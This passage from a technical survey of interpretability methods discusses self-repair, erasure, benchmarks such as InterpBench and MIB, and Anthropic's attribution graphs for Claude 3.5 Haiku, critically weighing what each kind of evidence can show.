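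The evidence that repair weakens as models grow is mixed. In a second family, OPT, both the smallest model (125 million parameters) and the largest (6.7 billion) repaired a substantial part of the damage when heads were removed, although Gupta and colleagues did not match the damage in that comparison. When they instead rounded the heads' weights to 4 bits, the larger models of both families repaired less. The 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model restored about 70% of its losses on factual prompts, while Pythia-6.9B restored about a third on IOI. The task and the size of the removed part may matter as much as the size of the model.

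### An early head whose output disappears

In all these experiments, removing a component understated its contribution. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, looked instead for a score that overstates a contribution. They studied GELU-4L, a four-layer model that Neel Nanda trained on web text and Python code for interpretability research.

Direct logit attribution treats whatever a component writes as if it stayed in the stream until the end. Elhage and colleagues had already speculated that this is often untrue. A transformer has far more neurons than the stream has dimensions, so some components may clear away old information to make room for new. To look for this, Janiak and colleagues used the projection ratio

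$$\text{PR}(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

where $b$ is a component's output and $a$ is the stream at some later point. The ratio is 1 if the output is still fully present and 0 if nothing remains along its direction. When $a$ is the output of another component, a negative ratio means that this component writes against $b$.

They calculated the ratio for every component on 300 samples of training text. The most striking result was for head 2 of layer 0 (L0H2). Its ratio stayed near 1 through the rest of layers 0 and 1, then the attention part of layer 2 reduced it to 0.12. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they erased a median of 90.7% of it (the middle half of the samples ranged from 70% to 113%).

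Janiak and colleagues tested whether the six heads write that vector in response to L0H2. They subtracted L0H2's output from what the six heads copy, but left it in the stream. The ratio after layer 2 was then 0.91 instead of 0.12, so most of the erasure is a response to what L0H2 wrote.

They next measured how the erasure affects the scores. At every position in 30 text samples, they took the model's two most likely next tokens and compared L0H2's score for the difference between them with the score for the part of the six heads' output that depended on L0H2. The correlation was −0.702 and the slope of the fitted line was −0.613, so on average the later heads cancelled about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

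That is less than 90.7% because the logit difference is measured along a different direction from the projection ratio. Suppose the early head writes (2, 0) and a later head writes (−1.8, 0.6). The projection ratio is −0.9, so the later head has erased 90% of the vector. If the logit difference is the sum of the two coordinates, the early head's score is 2 and the later head's is −1.2, which cancels only 60%. A projection ratio shows that a vector was removed from the stream, but the effect of the removal on the answer has to be calculated separately.

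### Four prompts with a constant score

Janiak and colleagues then built prompts on which L0H2's score would mislead a reader. They looked for tokens whose unembedding columns align with the head's usual output, and for each token they wrote a prompt that it would naturally continue.

| Prompt | Most likely next token | Second most likely | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
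| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
| A Python class definition that breaks off after "def" | two underscores | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

L0H2 has a substantial positive score on all four prompts. On the cupboard prompt, its score for "bottom" over "top" stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with unrelated text of the same length, using 300 different texts. The same happened on the other three prompts. They also did this to four other heads, the highest-scoring one on each prompt, and those scores changed drastically. L0H2 favours "bottom" whatever the text is about, rather than noticing "top" and suggesting its opposite, so its score does not help explain why the model completes the cupboard prompt with "bottom".

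Janiak and colleagues describe these as high scores "without direct effect". That is accurate if we replace the head's output with its output on other text, because the direct effect is then close to zero. If we replace the output with zeros instead, the direct effect equals the full score.

The four prompts also don't demonstrate erasure by themselves. A head could write the same vector on every text, and if that vector survived to the output, it would act as a fixed preference for certain words. The evidence that later heads cancel the vector comes from the random samples. The paper does not report how removing L0H2 changes the model's final preference for "bottom" on the four prompts. That test would have connected the two findings.

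The paper studies one head in one small model, using prompts designed to fool the method, so we can't infer from it how often such scores occur. But it shows that a high score on a sensible-looking prompt can be unrelated to the prompt. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers. This works because a constant push of 1 towards "bottom" counts as +1 when "bottom" is correct and "top" is the foil, and as −1 when the roles are reversed, so the two average to zero.

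### Telling the causes apart

When a head has a high score but removing it has little total effect, the next step is to check how the rest of the network changed after the removal, because each explanation for the mismatch predicts a different change.

| Explanation | Later component's score before and after the removal | Change to the experiment that makes the missing loss appear |
|---|---|---|
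| A later component takes over | Small, then larger | Hold that component at its original output |
| A later component had been erasing part of the contribution | Negative, then closer to zero | Hold that component at its original output |
| Normalisation amplifies what is left | Unchanged if one keeps the original divisor | Hold the divisor at its original value |
| The head writes the same vector on any text | Unchanged, because the replacement equals the original | Use zeros as the replacement |

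Holding a component at its original output is a good way to show that its response caused the repair, but its score on the intact run is needed to tell whether it is a backup or an eraser. Holding everything after the removed head fixed doesn't show which component caused the repair, because the result is the direct effect by definition. The test requires holding only a few chosen components fixed and comparing them with heads that barely respond, as Gupta and colleagues did.

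The apparent amount of backup also depends on whether one adds up the heads' responses or prevents them. In Pythia-12B, the net change in the remaining attention heads was only 0.07 logits, which suggests almost no backup, but preventing 34 selected heads from changing raised the loss by 0.30. One possible reason is that many heads respond and their changes partly cancel in the sum.

A negative score does not prove erasure either. If an early component drives both head A and a later component that opposes A, then A and the later component will have opposite scores on every prompt, even though neither affects the other. Rushing and Nanda therefore use the term "erasure" only where there is a causal link. The direct way to test for a causal link is to cut the path between the two components, as Janiak and colleagues did with L0H2.

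Completely dormant backups are the hardest to find. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that such a component can have the same activation, gradient and removal effect in the intact model as a component that does nothing. They therefore remove each candidate twice, once from the intact model and once after removing the main heads, and look for effects that grow. On IOI in GPT-2 Small, this ranked a known backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score from the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when they replaced the main heads with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, so the method responds to which heads are missing, not just to a weakened model.

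Varying the head's input is the easiest of these tests and should probably come first. It doesn't require deciding which later components to hold fixed, and it would have revealed the problem with L0H2 immediately.

### What each result can refute

A small removal effect shows that the model doesn't need the head under the chosen replacement, but the head may still have supplied the answer on the original run. In the self-repair row of the toy model, A supplied all of the support for the answer, and the same support would have come from elsewhere if A had been removed. Whether A was "responsible" for the answer depends partly on what the word means. McGrath and colleagues raise this question without settling it, and suggest that philosophical work on actual causation might help.

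Self-repair is a limited problem for many purposes. Rushing and Nanda point out that someone looking for a circuit only needs to identify the heads in it. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, so they will stay near the top of the list even if repair offsets 50% of the effect of removing them. The risk of missing a head is greatest for borderline heads, and for narrow tasks like IOI where repair can be almost complete.

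A high score shows only that a component wrote something in the direction of the answer. Later components may cancel it, and researchers have found a great deal of cancellation in the models they have examined. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) adds up all positive and negative contributions to the predicted token in 18 models and finds that the negative ones come to a median of seven times the net. Components therefore typically add 8 logits and subtract 7 for every logit that remains. This isn't necessarily all erasure, because the sum doesn't show which components respond to which. Still, a score of 3 can exceed the entire net contribution and be only a small part of the positive total.

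Oskin argues that most of the opposing mass is unrelated to the choice of word and comes from maintenance of the residual stream. In a model of GPT-2 Small's size, keeping eight neurons or attention channels at a position and zeroing all the others there was enough to produce the same token, while keeping eight random ones failed on all 115 predictions. This is an impressive result for scores that take the sign into account, but it is weaker evidence about the intact model, because zeroing the rest also removes nearly everything that opposed the token, leaving the few helpful components little to overcome.

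A component with a low score can still matter, as the early layers of the Chinchilla model illustrate. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* describes how this can happen with a single head. The head's output may point towards the answer only after a later feed-forward layer has transformed it, and no linear readout of the stream can detect that in advance. Later heads can also reverse the sign of a head's effect, so a head with a positive score can lower the answer's logit overall.

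In a case study about "Paris", a score of 3 for head A and a loss of only 0.2 when A is removed would not settle whether A retrieves the capital of France. If A's score stayed at 3 on prompts about Kenya and Japan, that claim would be wrong, regardless of the effect of removal. If the score vanished on those prompts, and the loss rose to nearly 3 when two later heads were held at their original outputs, the score would have correctly measured A's contribution, and the original loss would have been small because the later heads compensated for A's removal.

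## Cases in which the right answer is known

When an attribution score and a removal experiment disagree about an ordinary model, researchers cannot look up how the model found its answer. Some case studies avoid this problem by choosing a task or model for which the right answer is known. In some tasks it comes from grammar, which determines which word in a sentence fixes the form of another. Researchers can also build a model around an algorithm they chose, or treat a previously published circuit as correct.

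### Grammar as the answer key

In "A report about the Impressionists has", the verb is singular because its subject is "report". The nearer noun, "Impressionists", would take "have". We might therefore expect a good explanation of GPT-2's preference for "has" to attribute it mostly to "report". Ferrando and colleagues tested ALTI-Logit on pairs like this.

The method starts from direct logit attribution. It holds attention weights and normalisation factors fixed and divides each attention layer's score among the positions that layer reads. If the stream at each position represented only that position's token, adding these contributions over the layers would give a score for every token. Ferrando and colleagues call this simpler version Logit.

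By the middle of the network, however, the stream at "about" may also hold information copied from "report". ALTI, an earlier method, estimates what fraction of the stream at each position comes from each input token. It does this one layer at a time and multiplies the resulting matrices to trace the mixture back to the input. If $\Delta_j^l$ is the logit contribution that layer $l$ draws from position $j$, and $m_{j,s}^{l-1}$ is the share of token $s$ in the stream there, then

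$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_l \sum_j \Delta_j^l \, m_{j,s}^{l-1}$$

In the paper's example, the second position contributes 10 logits to a layer's prediction of "time", and the third contributes 4. The word "upon" makes up half of the stream at the second position and a quarter at the third, so its score is 10 × ½ + 4 × ¼ = 6. To explain the choice between a word and a foil, the method subtracts the foil's scores from the word's.

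The shares don't depend on the word being predicted, so "upon" would get half of the 10 logits even if everything at that position that favours "time" came from the other half of the mixture. The scores also leave out what the feed-forward layers add at the last position.

Most of the test sentences come from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatically acceptable. For each type of pair, a rule marks the word that determines which one is acceptable. Ferrando and colleagues ranked the tokens by score and took the reciprocal of the marked word's rank, so a method gets 1 for ranking it first and 0.5 for ranking it second. They compared their method with erasure, which deletes each token in turn and measures the resulting change, and with gradient-based methods. The table gives averages for GPT-2 Small.

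| Choice | Deciding word | ALTI-Logit | Logit | Erasure | Gradient norm | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karla could listen to herself/himself | Karla | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| The driver sees that unlucky person/people | that | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| A report about the Impressionists has/have | report | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| Gerald is hated by the teachers/pie | hated | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
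| Even Danielle also/ever leaves | Even | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | the indirect object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.25 |

Ferrando and colleagues conclude that their two methods consistently agree with the linguistic evidence better than the other methods do. That is a fair summary of the results for subject-verb agreement, especially when the subject and verb are far apart, but not for the sentences about Gerald and Danielle, where the gradient norm agrees with the evidence much better. On the Danielle-type sentences, ALTI-Logit does worse than a random order.

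Matching a linguist's cue also doesn't prove that the model used it. Ferrando and colleagues partly addressed this problem by dropping two sets of sentences such as "Many people have", in which either "many" or "people" could determine the verb. But a model might also prefer "person" to "people" after "unlucky" regardless of the determiner, and a method that correctly attributed the prediction to "unlucky" would score lower. A method can also score well without examining the model. In pairs such as "these children/child", the deciding word comes immediately before the prediction, so a method that always named the last word of the prompt would score 1.

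In IOI, the answer key marks the name to be copied, "Mary". Experiments on the IOI circuit suggest that the model uses the repetition of "John" to determine which name to copy. A method that holds attention weights fixed credits the copied word, as the answer key does, so the perfect scores of 1.00 on IOI don't measure whether the method can find the repetition.

A better test would change the cue, for example by replacing "report" with "reports", and check whether the model switches to "have" and the scores change accordingly. Ferrando and colleagues did not use interventions of this kind inside the model, and they recommend their method as a debugging tool to use alongside others. They found that the marked words contributed less when GPT-2 XL chose the wrong word. This is consistent with the model relying on those words, but the contributions are terms in a logit difference that is lower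 on every mistake, so some contributions had to be smaller.

### Programs compiled into transformers

If researchers set the weights themselves, they know which algorithm the model runs. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer. An operation applied to each token separately becomes a feed-forward layer, and an operation that selects positions and averages their values becomes an attention head.

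Their main example computes the fraction of tokens up to each position that are "x". For the input "xacx" the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. A feed-forward layer writes a variable that is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere. An attention head then averages that variable over the positions up to the current one. The compiled model's residual stream has 14 dimensions, of which 12 hold the input, one holds the first variable and one holds the average.

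This makes the answer key exact, but it also makes attribution much easier than in an ordinary model. The compiler gives every variable its own dimensions throughout the network, so later components don't overwrite earlier ones. It also leaves out layer normalisation. These choices remove two of the main causes of wrong contribution scores, erasure and a changing normalisation factor. Most of the weights and activations are zero, so a method could find many of the relevant parts just by looking for components that write anything.

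Lindner and colleagues say that the compiled models are not necessarily realistic. They compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions with a learned projection, which forces variables to share dimensions. This makes the stream more like an ordinary one, but components that were empty before stay empty.

### Training a model to follow a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) keeps the known algorithm but trains the weights. It assigns each step of a program to a component of a new transformer. During training, the program runs on one input, but the result of one step is replaced with that step's result on a second input. The same replacement is made in the component assigned to that step, and the transformer is trained to give the program's new output.

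This procedure still allows components with no assigned step to contribute to the computation. Gupta and colleagues prevent this with an additional training objective, which requires the transformer to give the original answer when an unassigned component's activation is replaced with its value on another input. They trained their 16 main models until both conditions held on every validation example. The collection now has 86 models, including a small one for a simplified version of the IOI circuit.

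These models have weights distributed much like those of ordinarily trained models, but each is tiny and does only one task. An unassigned component can also write the same vector on every input, since replacing that vector with itself changes nothing. When Gupta and colleagues replaced the components' outputs with their averages, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros, some outside it did too. A contribution score measured from zero could therefore be high for a component outside the known circuit, as it was for the head in GELU-4L that favoured "bottom" on any text.

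One study compared five methods for finding circuits by the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit gets a higher score than one outside it. ACDC, which tests connections by patching them and discards those that make little difference, did best. Attribution patching applied to connections (EAP) did poorly, but a version that uses integrated gradients (EAP-IG) was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

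EAP's failure may have more to do with these models than with EAP. Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients were very small, possibly because they had trained the models to perfection. They present the collection as a worst-case test, arguing that a method that fails on it won't give faithful results in large models. That doesn't follow if training to perfection creates a difficulty that ordinary models lack.

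### A shared benchmark

Comparisons between methods are hard to interpret when every paper uses its own tasks and measures. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, fix both. In the circuit part of their benchmark, a method ranks the connections of a model for a task, and the benchmark builds circuits from the top of the ranking, in sizes from 0.1% to 100% of all connections. It replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from a counterfactual prompt. If $m$ is the logit difference between the correct answer and the counterfactual one, the faithfulness of circuit $C$ is

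$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. Suppose that $m$ is 4 for the model and −4 for the empty circuit. A circuit with a difference of 2 has a faithfulness of 0.75. A circuit that includes the helpful components but omits the ones that oppose the answer might reach 8, for a faithfulness of 1.5.

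Mueller and colleagues argue that researchers had been using one word for two goals, and they define a measure for each. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of $f$ against circuit size, so the circuit at 1.5 scores better. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so the circuit at 0.75 scores better. CMD is the relevant measure for a claim about how the model works, because a circuit that left out the negative heads of IOI, for example, would still do well on CPR.

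The tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. The models range from GPT-2 Small to the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues also trained one model, in the style of InterpBench, with a known IOI circuit. The table gives some of the results. Higher AUROC and lower CMD are better.

| Method | AUROC, known circuit | CMD, IOI in GPT-2 Small | CMD, IOI in Qwen-2.5 | CMD, IOI in Llama-3.1 |
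|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, moving the inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| EAP-IG, moving the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.83 |

EAP-IG with moving inputs had the best average on both CMD and CPR. EAP, which had done badly on InterpBench, scored nearly as well on many tasks.

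The two kinds of answer don't agree well. Patching each connection separately gives the best CMD on GPT-2 Small but is worse than random at finding the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of removing many. Of these methods, information flow routes are the closest to a contribution score, because they compare the vector one component writes with the vector another receives, without any intervention. They do as well as EAP-IG with moving inputs on the known circuit but worse than random on IOI in Llama, possibly because they don't take the answer into account. That also led to weak rankings in the experiments that removed ten neurons. The AUROC column covers only one known circuit, though, so it can't support strong conclusions.

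The CMD figures are less precise than they look. The area is measured on a linear scale of circuit size, so circuits with 50% to 100% of the connections take up half the scale. A method whose circuits recovered nothing with up to 1% of the connections, and everything with 2% or more, would have a CMD of about 0.015. That is close to the best scores in the table, although a circuit small enough for a person to study might have to be below 1%. The size measure also counts all of an included component's outgoing connections, which puts rankings of whole heads or layers at a disadvantage.

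Later entries improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on eight methods from three teams. One team averaged the scores of several methods and raised CPR for IOI in GPT-2 Small to 2.43, from 1.85 for EAP-IG with moving inputs. Another recalculated the scores on resampled data and dropped connections whose sign was unstable. This method's CMD was often among the best, but on colour questions in Llama it was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG with moving inputs. Arad and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly best, because the ranking depends on the measure. They did not compare running times.

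The averaging method also has a CMD of 0.03 on the same task. The same circuits can't have produced both results, because an area of 2.43 under the curve implies a CMD (the distance from 1) of at least 1.43. Presumably one set of circuits contains the connections with the highest positive scores, and the other contains those with the largest scores of either sign. So even a method that leads on one measure and does well on the other doesn't give a single explanation that is best on both.

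### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Geng and colleagues tested whether ranking two equal-sized circuits by a faithfulness score identifies the better one. They used the IOI circuit, three other published circuits and ten InterpBench models. In every case, they judged a circuit by how often it gives the model's answer on new prompts. When the worse circuit gets the better score, they call the error an objective-level recovery gap, because a better search can't fix it.

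The score often fails badly when activations are replaced with zeros. On one InterpBench model, it ranked an altered circuit above the built-in one in 71.7% of comparisons, and those altered circuits matched the model's answers less often, by an average of 61 percentage points. When activations from other prompts were used instead, the altered circuit ranked higher in 1.1% of comparisons on that model.

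The problem also affects circuits found by automatic methods. Across ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and a method that learns which connections to keep, the worse of two circuits scored higher in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs on the published tasks, even when the replacement activations came from other prompts. The average loss in these cases was only 1 or 2 percentage points. Each circuit was tested on 100 prompts with three replacements each, so a loss of 1 point is 3 runs in 300, and some of the wrong choices are probably ties decided by chance. In the experiments with deliberately altered circuits, 333 of 2,879 wrong choices under this replacement led to a loss of at least 5 points, which is harder to attribute to chance.

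Geng and colleagues attribute the wrong choices to what they call context distortion. Replacing everything outside a circuit changes the inputs to the components inside it, and some circuits tolerate this better than others. To test this explanation, they took 100 wrong choices and restored some of the original signals outside both circuits. In 96 cases, they found a restoration that made the score rank the better circuit first and that also worked on new prompts. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough. This is good evidence that the replaced signals matter, but the search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so it would be useful to know how often the same search could reverse a correct choice.

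Their own results also show a limit of their definition of "better". On all ten InterpBench models, the circuits that EAP-IG found gave the model's answer at least as often, on average, as the built-in circuit of the same size. On one model the figures were 100% for EAP-IG's circuits and 97.8% for the built-in one, so a test of behaviour alone would rank a substitute above the true mechanism. We should require an explanation to match the model on new prompts, but a match doesn't show that the explanation describes the mechanism.

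### Published circuits as the answer key

For ordinary models, the closest substitute for a known right answer is the published work of earlier researchers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* describes an AI agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, that received the components of six published circuits and had to work out what each one does. It could run standard experiments such as activation patching and the logit lens. GPT-5 then matched its descriptions to the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better than a version that received a fixed set of results and could not run experiments.

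Some of the disagreements suggest that the answer key may be wrong. Earlier researchers labelled head 2.6 of Pythia-160M a "previous-token head" in the IOI circuit, but on 150 examples of ordinary text, it attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. The label might still fit IOI prompts better than ordinary text, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show the pattern either. Several heads in a circuit that tracks which object is in which box also didn't consistently match their published description.

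Agreement is also hard to interpret, because Claude, like GPT-5, knew the IOI circuit from memory. In one case, the version without experiments used the published term "name mover". Claude could also guess a plausible algorithm for the boxes task. To see how much memory contributed, the experimenters mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance hardly fell until scrambled results made up more than 70% of the mixture, then dropped sharply. The drop shows that the agent used the evidence. Its resistance to smaller amounts of noise could come from memory or from patterns still visible through the noise.

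The paper proposes a measure that doesn't require a published answer to compare against. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. The experimenters swapped the weights that determine where a head attends, and separately those that determine what it copies. They then scored each grouping from −1 to 1 by whether heads in the same group were more interchangeable than heads in different groups. Published groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random ones between −0.28 and −0.18. The published groups are better than chance, but by this measure they are not sharply separated. For acronyms, the agent's best grouping scored 0.30 and the published one scored 0.16.

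Swapping can show that two heads belong together, but not what they do. A group labelled "copies capitals" would get the same score if it were labelled "copies famous cities".

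## Case studies in large deployed models

Most of the cases so far come from small research models. In March 2025, Anthropic published attributions for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model it had released in October 2024. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies it to Haiku. The method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the steps that lead from the tokens of one prompt to one output token.

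### Replacing neurons with features

Unlike direct logit attribution, which only credits a component for what it writes, an attribution graph also traces that credit back through earlier steps. Single neurons are awkward units for this because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Ameisen and colleagues therefore train a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the feed-forward layers using more interpretable units called features.

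A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and every later one:

$$a^{l} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{l}\, x^{l}) \qquad\qquad \hat{y}^{l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l}\, a^{k}$$

Here $x^l$ is the residual stream, $a^l$ holds the activations of the features in layer $l$, and $\hat{y}^l$ approximates the layer's real output $y^l$. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds a threshold. Training penalises the approximation error, and it also penalises feature activity so that few features are active at once. The transcoder for Haiku has 30 million features, of which an average of 235 are active at each token.

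Letting a feature write to many layers shortens the graph. On a prompt about Copenhagen and Denmark, transcoders trained separately for each layer gave a path of seven "Copenhagen" features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features of layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that it misrepresents the original model if that model strengthens the signal layer by layer.

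A replacement model uses the imitations in place of all the feed-forward layers. The best replacement for an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The imitations are less accurate for Haiku, with a normalised error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the research model.

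These errors build up from layer to layer, so the researchers make a separate local replacement model for each prompt. They add the error, $y^l - \hat{y}^l$, back at every layer and position, and freeze the attention patterns and normalisation divisors. The output then matches the original exactly by construction, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

The added corrections appear in the graph as error nodes. They feed into later nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to an error node stops there.

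### How the graph assigns credit

With attention and normalisation frozen, each feature has a linear effect on the input to a later one. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths between them, including those through attention heads. The edges into a feature sum to its input before the threshold. With invented numbers, a feature that promotes "Austin" might receive 3 from a "Texas" feature, 2 from a feature for capitals, −1 from a feature that opposes it, and 2 from error nodes, for a total of 6.

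To rank the nodes, Ameisen and colleagues take absolute values and divide by their sum, which is 8 here. "Texas" gets a share of 0.375, the opposing feature 0.125 and the error nodes 0.25. For each node, they multiply the shares along every path to the output and add the results. If "Dallas" has a share of 0.8 in "Texas", the path through "Texas" adds 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.3 to its score. Because the ranking uses absolute values, it keeps nodes that strongly oppose the answer. Pruning the lowest-ranked nodes typically shrinks the graph by a factor of ten and reduces the behaviour it explains by about 20%.

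On a sample of 20 prompts, this measure of influence predicted the effect of ablating a feature better than the feature's direct edge to the output did. The graph is less reliable for long paths than for single edges. When the researchers made the same change to the 18-layer model and its local replacement, the effects one layer later had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably in later layers.

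### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin.

Lindsey and colleagues computed the graph and labelled its features by reading the texts that activate them. They then manually grouped features with related meanings. One of the "Texas" features, for example, responds to text about law and government in Texas. The simplified graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "say Austin", a group of features that promote the word "Austin". Another path runs from "capital" through "say a capital" to "say Austin". "Dallas" features also connect directly to "Austin" features, so a shortcut seems to operate alongside the two-step path.

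If the attribution graph is right, inhibiting the "Dallas" features should weaken "Texas" but not "say a capital", and inhibiting the "capital" features should weaken "say a capital" but not "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues tested this in Haiku itself, and both predictions held. The model named the capitals of other states when they inhibited "Dallas", and gave answers that weren't capitals when they inhibited "say a capital".

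The procedure may have guaranteed some of this agreement. It calculates the altered feed-forward outputs once, up to a chosen layer, and keeps them fixed, so the direct effect of one feature on another has to match the graph up to that layer. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence.

The researchers inhibited a feature by setting its activation to a negative multiple of the original, because setting it to zero often changed the output too little. If a feature adds 2 to a logit, setting its activation to zero lowers the logit by 2, but multiplying the activation by −2 lowers it by 6. The size of the effect therefore does not measure what the feature contributes in normal use.

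The most convincing experiment replaced the intermediate step. Lindsey and colleagues ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and identified the features for California. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Swaps with other places also worked, though places that aren't US states needed a stronger intervention.

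This shows that disturbing the "Texas" features does not merely break the answer. It is weaker evidence for the second step, because the California features might make "Sacramento" more likely whatever the prompt asks about California. Repeating the swap on "Fact: the largest city in the state containing Dallas is" would separate the two explanations, because a model that combines the state with the question should answer "Los Angeles".

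The experimenters, who work for the model's developer, fixed the labels and groups before measuring any effects, which is good practice. However, Ameisen and colleagues say they typically tried interventions up to several different layers and used the one with the largest effect. The account of the Dallas case also describes no control with an equally strong intervention on random features.

Evidence from other models makes the two-step account more plausible. *MicroLens* used a different method to make the swap in a Gemma model and got the same result. *ADAG* (2026) reports that Arora and colleagues found very similar circuitry in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, again by interpreting graphs by hand. This finding replicates the graph, which is weaker evidence than replicating the swap.

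Much of the later work uses public tools. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a library for open-weight models, and Neuronpedia hosts joint replications and extensions by researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind. Some projects try to automate labelling. *ADAG* sorts the parts of its graphs into 64 clusters and has a language model describe them. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write four or five variants of a prompt, such as the Dallas one, that keep its structure but change the entities.

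### Selection, labels and failures

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they highlight are all successes, which they call "undoubtedly a biased sample", and even these capture only a small fraction of what the model does. Because the researchers chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, the figure does not estimate how often the method would work on ordinary text. Wider testing would be laborious, since according to Anthropic it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words.

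Selecting prompts with readable graphs makes it hard to say how Haiku usually answers questions like the Dallas prompt, because the model may work differently on prompts whose graphs are unreadable. The selection doesn't weaken the "Sacramento" result as evidence about the Dallas prompt itself.

The labels are another source of error, and arithmetic gave the researchers a rare chance to check them. For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", they plotted each feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found many mistakes in the labels they had based on text examples alone. One feature they had thought represented sums ending in 5 actually responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Nobody can list every possible input for a "Texas" feature, so similar mistakes there would be harder to find.

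The same prompt shows how a single intervention can make an explanation look better supported than it is. When the researchers suppressed the features for the final digit 6, Haiku answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for the final digit 9 should have given 92, from adding 6 to 6, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into such numbers.

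The graph sometimes fails completely. One prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, and Haiku refused. The researchers couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes.

The graph also shows only active features, although inactive features can matter to an explanation. Familiar names suppress Haiku's "can't answer" features, which are active by default. Explaining why the model answers a question about Michael Jordan therefore requires knowing why those features are off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about him with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin".

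### Attributing attention patterns

Freezing attention leaves another gap. Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The March graph traces this to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show why the heads attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues considered their graphs essentially useless for many prompts of this kind. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) added attributions for the attention patterns.

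If we describe the stream at the query position (where the head writes) and at the key position (which it reads) as sums of feature vectors, the head's attention score before softmax becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{i}\sum_{j} a_i\, b_j\, \big(v_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, v_j\big) + \text{terms with biases and errors}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the query, $b_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the key, $v_i$ and $v_j$ are the features' vectors, and $W_{QK}$ is a matrix learned by the head. Each term is the amount by which one pair of features raises or lowers the score. The formula doesn't fully explain the attention weight, because softmax makes the weight depend on the scores at the other positions too.

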